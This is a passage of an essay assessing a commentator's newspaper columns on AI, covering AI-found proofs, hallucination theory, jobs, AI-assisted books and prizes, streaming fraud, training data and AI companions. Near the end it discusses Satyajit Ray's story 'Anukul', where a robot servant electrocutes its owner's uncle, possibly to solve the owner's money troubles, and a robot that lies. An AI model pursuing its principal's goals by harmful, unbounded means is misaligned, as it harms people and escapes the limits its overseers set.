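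Chomsky and his co-authors also made a more testable claim, that such programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". A mathematical result from late 2026 is strong evidence against it. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. For decades nobody knew whether an exception was possible, and the paper constructs one. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

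In October OpenAI had released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof, though Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that it did not properly credit the human work it rested on. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, which weakens any defence of Chomsky based on that debt, and no search could have found a proof that did not yet exist.

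The statistical theory of hallucination has trouble accounting for such discoveries. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't contain. This definition counts a new theorem as a hallucination because it ignores the proof, which distinguishes the two.

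Whether a proof amounts to an explanation is a harder question. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which accepts that AI can now solve major problems but describes solving them as only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Chomsky and his co-authors made a similar complaint, but they denied that the programs had an ability, whereas the medallists grant the ability and worry about what it does to mathematics. Their worry is reasonable, because a computer can certify every step of a proof that doesn't help its readers understand the result. But a short construction that people have read and checked at least shows why the general claim fails, which is a good part of what people want from an explanation.

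The other authorities in the Deccan Herald column support Biswas less than he thought. Kate Crawford argued in her 2021 book *Atlas of AI* that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. Her first point, that it consumes natural resources, energy and a great deal of human labour, remains true however capable the systems become. Biswas added that humans design and program it, but that is what "artificial" normally means. Her second point, that its statistical logic differs from human thought, shows a difference in kind, but whether AI should therefore not be called "intelligent" depends on how the word is defined.

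Hans Moravec's observation that machines can match adult reasoning more easily than a one-year-old's perception is hard to reconcile with Biswas's statement, in the same column, that AI can "only tackle specific problems" for which people designed it. ChatGPT was already writing verse and computer code, though nobody had built it specifically for either.

Piero Scaruffi's argument has held up better. He wrote in 2018 that most of the apparent intelligence of machines comes from the environment that humans structure for them. Formal mathematics is an extremely structured environment, with exact rules and a program that can check every step. The open-ended legal and medical conversations in Fan and colleagues' test have much less structure.

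## His views on jobs, education, writing and art

Biswas only partly shared the excitement about chatbots in early 2023. In January he cited ChatGPT's million users in five days as a sign that it had taken the internet by storm. A few months later, in the column on hallucinations, he complained of "a lot of hoopla". His example was Alphabet, Google's parent company, which lost more than $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in a demonstration.

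Bard's error was only one reason Alphabet's shares fell. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger reported for Reuters that a company event had also "failed to dazzle" and that investors feared Google was losing ground to Microsoft. The shares fell by as much as 9% that day, but they had risen 15% since the start of the year, so even at the day's low they were up about 5%. The episode is good evidence that investors were betting heavily on guesses about chatbots, but we can't infer much from it about how much harm a chatbot's mistakes do.

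In January Biswas had also offered a general rule, that people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and grossly underestimate the long-term ones. This is usually called Amara's law, after the American forecaster Roy Amara. It is very hard to test because it doesn't specify when the short term ends. Failure by ChatGPT in 2024 would have fitted the rule, and so would success in 2034. The rule also comes from remembering technologies that succeeded and overlooking those that vanished, whose long-term effects nobody underestimated. Biswas, a statistician, might have pointed out this bias.

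For the short term, he relied on an exchange about GPT-3. The Guardian ran an opinion piece by the program in 2020, and the privacy campaigner Albert Fox Cahn replied that it was "useless without human inputs and edits". Cahn had a point, since the newspaper's editors had assembled the piece from eight drafts. But how much editing a program needs can change quickly, so the exchange is limited evidence on Biswas's question of whether ChatGPT could replace people.

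### Jobs

He wrote that some people thought ChatGPT might make playwrights, professors, programmers and journalists obsolete. In January he mentioned the economist Paul Krugman's worry about knowledge workers, but his own view was closer to that of the Irish writer John Naughton, who thought ChatGPT was at best an assistant. He was more alarmed in his Statesman column, which described a threat to white-collar jobs "unlike any other technology in recent memory".

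Biswas then asked ChatGPT about it. It replied that complete replacement was unlikely in the near future, that some people with a college education might lose their jobs and that AI could also create new ones. The answer was sensible but hardly evidence, since the program had learned it from what people were writing by 2021. When ChatGPT praised Google's search engine, Biswas wondered whether that was "just an artificial statement from artificial intelligence", and he should have asked the same about its answer on jobs.

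Biswas made a fuller argument that November in *AI and the global job market*. This column and his later ones on books and on Ray are available in full, not just in summary. He was responding to Elon Musk, who had just told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that "There will come a point where no job is needed". Musk said people could still work for personal satisfaction, but AI would be able to do everything. Biswas found this as frightening as the 80-hour weeks that Musk had demanded of Twitter's staff a year earlier.

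Biswas preferred the forecast John Maynard Keynes made in a 1930 essay. Keynes predicted that within a century technology would make people so productive that they would need to work only three hours a day, five days a week. Biswas listed more recent proposals of the same kind, including a twelve-hour week from Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and one five-hour day a week from the Chinese economist Justin Yifu Lin. He also cited a Cambridge-led study which found that people got the full mental-health benefit of paid work from eight hours a week.

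Musk's and Keynes's forecasts are closer than Biswas made them sound. Musk also promised a "universal high income", and Keynes thought people would work fifteen hours a week largely because they would otherwise be restless. The important difference is where people's income comes from. In a fifteen-hour week most adults still earn a wage, whereas in a world without jobs they depend on assets they own or on the government. Biswas wrote that a world without work might be dystopian, but he did not discuss who would receive the income.

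He also claimed that there would "inevitably be less work" for humans and that AI might create additional employment. Both can be true if each person works fewer hours. A hundred people working 40 hours a week do 4,000 hours of work in total. If AI cut that total to 3,600 and the working week fell to 15 hours, employers would need 240 people. With a 40-hour week they would need only 90, so his claim about additional employment depends on people working shorter hours.

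Keynes expected living standards in the leading economies to rise between four and eight times, and they broadly have, but full-time workers there still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. Biswas opened the column with N. R. Narayana Murthy, a founder of the software company Infosys, who wanted young Indians to work 70 hours a week. Murthy's view is a fair sign of what employers do with higher productivity, but Biswas didn't weigh it against Keynes's prediction. He concluded that the job market may turn out as Keynes expected, and added, "At least, we may hope so."

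Faster work does not automatically mean shorter hours or fewer jobs. Suppose that in programming, one of the four occupations he discusses, writing code takes up half of a 40-hour week and AI doubles its speed. The other half, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, takes as long as before. The week's work now takes 30 hours, so a programmer who still works 40 gets a third more done, not twice as much.

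An employer could then accept the same output in a 30-hour week, the sort of change Keynes expected, or ask for a third more output in the old 40 hours. Murthy's 70-hour week suggests that some employers would choose the extra output.

The number of jobs also depends on customer demand. If each programmer produced a third more, firms would need only 75% as many programmers to meet the same demand, but as many as before if customers wanted a third more software.

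Programmers were not obsolete by late 2026, but Musk gave no date, so this does not refute him. The question is more pressing for India than Biswas's global examples suggest. According to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*, most South Asian workers have little exposure to AI because so many do agricultural or manual jobs, but young, moderately educated workers in information technology and business services are vulnerable. Murthy helped to build those industries.

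Biswas wrote almost nothing about education or academic writing in the columns that can be found. He listed professors among the threatened occupations and mentioned that ChatGPT could write essays, but he did not discuss what either meant for students or universities.

### Books and the acceptable use of AI

He has written much more about literature. Biswas (2024), in *AI edition of books*, considered whether AI should complete novels their authors left unfinished. He opened with a sentence about Twitter from an "1897 story" by the English humorist Jerome K. Jerome, then revealed that GPT-3 had written it in 2020. The German artist Mario Klingemann had given the program only the title "The Importance of Being on Twitter", Jerome's name and the first word.

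Biswas wrote that an AI can "perfectly emulate" an author's style if its training data includes a large portion of the author's writings, and he called this "simple". But in early 2023 he had called ChatGPT's imitation of Tagore, a prolific writer, rubbish. He noted that AI had since improved, but his only example of a successful imitation of a dead author was Klingemann's, which predated the failed Tagore poem.

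His case for having AI finish the books is that readers might enjoy learning what happens to Charlotte Heywood in Jane Austen's *Sanditon*, and publishers would make money from selling it. But he also observed that an unfinished book leaves its readers free to guess the ending. An AI ending need not take that freedom away, because the original fragment still exists and, as he pointed out, different models would write different endings.

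He considered "the rights of the departed" the most crucial difficulty. It is serious, but it applies to human writers too. The estates of Agatha Christie and Ian Fleming have approved new novels by other people, and many authors have tried to finish Dickens's *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. If they may do so without Dickens's consent, an objection to AI needs some other basis. Deceiving readers would be a better reason to object, but a label such as "AI edition" would largely solve that problem.

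Biswas also worried that an AI might mention the internet when imitating Dickens, or drones when imitating Virgil, since GPT-3 had mentioned Twitter when imitating Jerome. That criticism was unfair, because Klingemann had put Twitter in the title he gave GPT-3.

The column's hardest case is Rie Kudan, who won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's top literary awards, and acknowledged that ChatGPT had written about 5% of her novel word for word. The judges had no objection. Biswas called such books "half-human, half-AI works", though 5% is far less than half. He asked how to balance reality and morality but didn't propose an answer.

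He returned to the question in late 2025, after New Zealand's Ockham awards made the opposite decision. He wrote in The Tribune that the organisers had disqualified Stephanie Johnson's *Obligate Carnivore* and Elizabeth Smither's *Angel Train* from a fiction prize worth NZ$65,000 because their covers, not their texts, involved AI. "Where is the lakshman rekha?" he asked. In popular versions of the Ramayana, Lakshmana draws this line around Sita's hut to protect her, and Indians use the phrase for a limit nobody should cross.

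Only the opening paragraph and a summary line of that column are available, and neither specifies where the line is. The summary line comes closest to a rule, stating that people must shield human creativity until AI becomes "a new form of art", but it gives no way of telling when that has happened. Shielding human creativity could also delay this. Photography became an art because people used cameras and showed the results, and an AI art would presumably have to develop in the same way.

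A simple measure of AI use would help little, as the two prizes show. A book with 5% of its text from ChatGPT won one, while two books with no AI in their writing were excluded from the other. The Ockham rule is harder to defend, because the prize is for fiction and authors seldom design their own covers. A strict rule also gives writers a reason to keep quiet about using AI, and Kudan's 5% is public knowledge because she mentioned it.

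Australia's music charts have since adopted a more precise rule. According to Business Today's *AI generated music faces a chart ban in Australia* (2026), a release can enter the charts only if a person wrote the song and people sang the lead vocal and played the "primary instruments". A similar rule for fiction would have let both New Zealand books back in, because it would apply to the main creative work and not the packaging. Kudan would still need a ruling on her 5%, though, and "primary instruments" is an awkward idea in electronic music.

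### Music, money and data

By March 2026 Biswas was writing about what AI might do to artists' incomes. His column on AI music is known only from its headline and summary line in Business Standard. The summary describes a fear that AI will consume every art form in history, produce "an infinite number of garbage products" and push artists into poverty. Biswas may have been reporting other people's fear, and he may have argued against it.

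It might seem that garbage could not ruin anyone, since listeners would ignore it. The way streaming services usually pay makes the fear more plausible. A service sets aside a pool of money R and divides it according to plays, so an artist with s plays out of a total of S receives R × s/S. If fraudsters add F fake plays, the artist receives

R × s/(S + F)

*How AI-generated music is emerging as a threat to streaming royalties* (Business Standard, 2026) describes music companies and platforms tightening their rules because AI has made it easier to create both fake songs and fake streams. If one play in ten is fake, every honest artist loses 10% of their royalties, even though no person has listened to the fake songs. In 2024, American prosecutors accused Michael Smith of collecting more than $10 million by having bots play AI-generated songs billions of times.

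Fraud is a narrower problem than the one in his headline, and platforms can fight it by catching the bots. Evidence of fraud doesn't establish that AI music is driving musicians into poverty. AI music would do that only if real listeners switched to it in large numbers, or if film-makers and advertisers stopped hiring composers.

The fear that AI will "consume" existing art is about training data, which Biswas had discussed in his early 2025 column on DeepSeek. He reported that Universal Music Group had asked Spotify and Apple Music to keep its songs away from AI developers, and that Margaret Atwood and Philip Pullman had signed a letter demanding payment for the use of their books. OpenAI argued that training on copyrighted work is "fair use" because it serves a new, transformative purpose. Biswas quoted two American journalists who thought it absurd for OpenAI, a company built on other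 people's data, to complain that DeepSeek had taken data from it.

The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't settle either dispute. The novelists accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright, whereas OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of breaking its terms of service, so OpenAI could be right in both disputes or in neither. Distillation doesn't help the novelists either. If one company trains a model on their books without paying them, and another company trains a second model on the first one's answers, the second company gets some of the benefit too, and the novelists have to pursue both.

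Indian publishers had gone to the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from accessing their books, while India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was stressing the importance of distillation to the country's own AI plans. Biswas asked how India would handle these competing interests and gave Vaishnaw's answer rather than his own.

### Ray's robots and AI companions

Biswas's May 2025 column *Satyajit Ray's timeless AI conundrum still echoes in today's world* is about living with AI. His main example is "Anukul", a 1976 story about a robot servant. When Nikunja hires Anukul, the salesperson warns him never to hit it. Nikunja later runs short of money and tells the robot, which starts working on a solution. Nikunja's uncle Nibaran then slaps Anukul, the robot electrocutes him, and Nikunja inherits 1.15 million rupees.

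Biswas noticed that the killing has two possible explanations. It was apparently retaliation, but it also solved Nikunja's money troubles. He was more interested in the first kind of story, in which a machine becomes "a sentient entity with goals and aspirations", and he described this as AI turning into artificial general intelligence. That term normally means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, whether or not it has feelings. The second explanation is more disturbing because it requires no feelings, only a servant that tries to solve its owner's problems without limits on what it will do.

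He also compared Bidhushekhar, a robot in Ray's first Professor Shonku story that lies about the inhabitants of another planet, to a chatbot giving made-up or racist answers. The comparison is loose because lying means knowingly saying something false, which a chatbot does not do when it invents a birthday.

Biswas wrote about Compu, Ray's computer brain, in both 2023 and 2025, and the two columns best show how his concerns changed. In the first, he asked whether chatbots might one day rebel as Compu did, and answered, "Maybe not anytime soon, one hopes." In the second, he joked that neither ChatGPT nor Gemini had yet called a question foolish, but he devoted most of the column to the moral problems of sharing a life with machines.

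His emphasis changed more than his opinions did. He had worried about jobs and about trust in information from the start, and the 2024 column on books still ended with AI's hallucinations and its lack of "a sense of reality". But he no longer took comfort in such failings. Catching a mistake in his first session with ChatGPT had left him "feeling calmer", while in the summary of the music column, bad output is part of the threat.

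The May 2026 column on AI companions goes furthest in this direction, though again only the headline and summary line are available. According to the summary in Business Standard, people are getting lonelier while AI becomes "more sensitive, emotionally developed each day", so our dependence on it may grow. In 2023, Biswas would probably have objected to "emotionally developed" and called it pattern matching. That objection hardly affects the worry about dependence, since people can become attached to a program that feels nothing.

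So far, few people report an emotional bond with an AI system. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that under 10% of 25- to 34-year-olds said they felt one, and no other group had a higher rate. AI companions may also have some good effects. Axios mentions chatbots that let autistic adults practise conversation, and people who find a bot easier to talk to because it doesn't judge them.

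The evidence of harm is suggestive. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* describes a study of about 1,000 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more attached to it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to use it. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Only a trial that also randomly assigned the amount of use could distinguish between these explanations.
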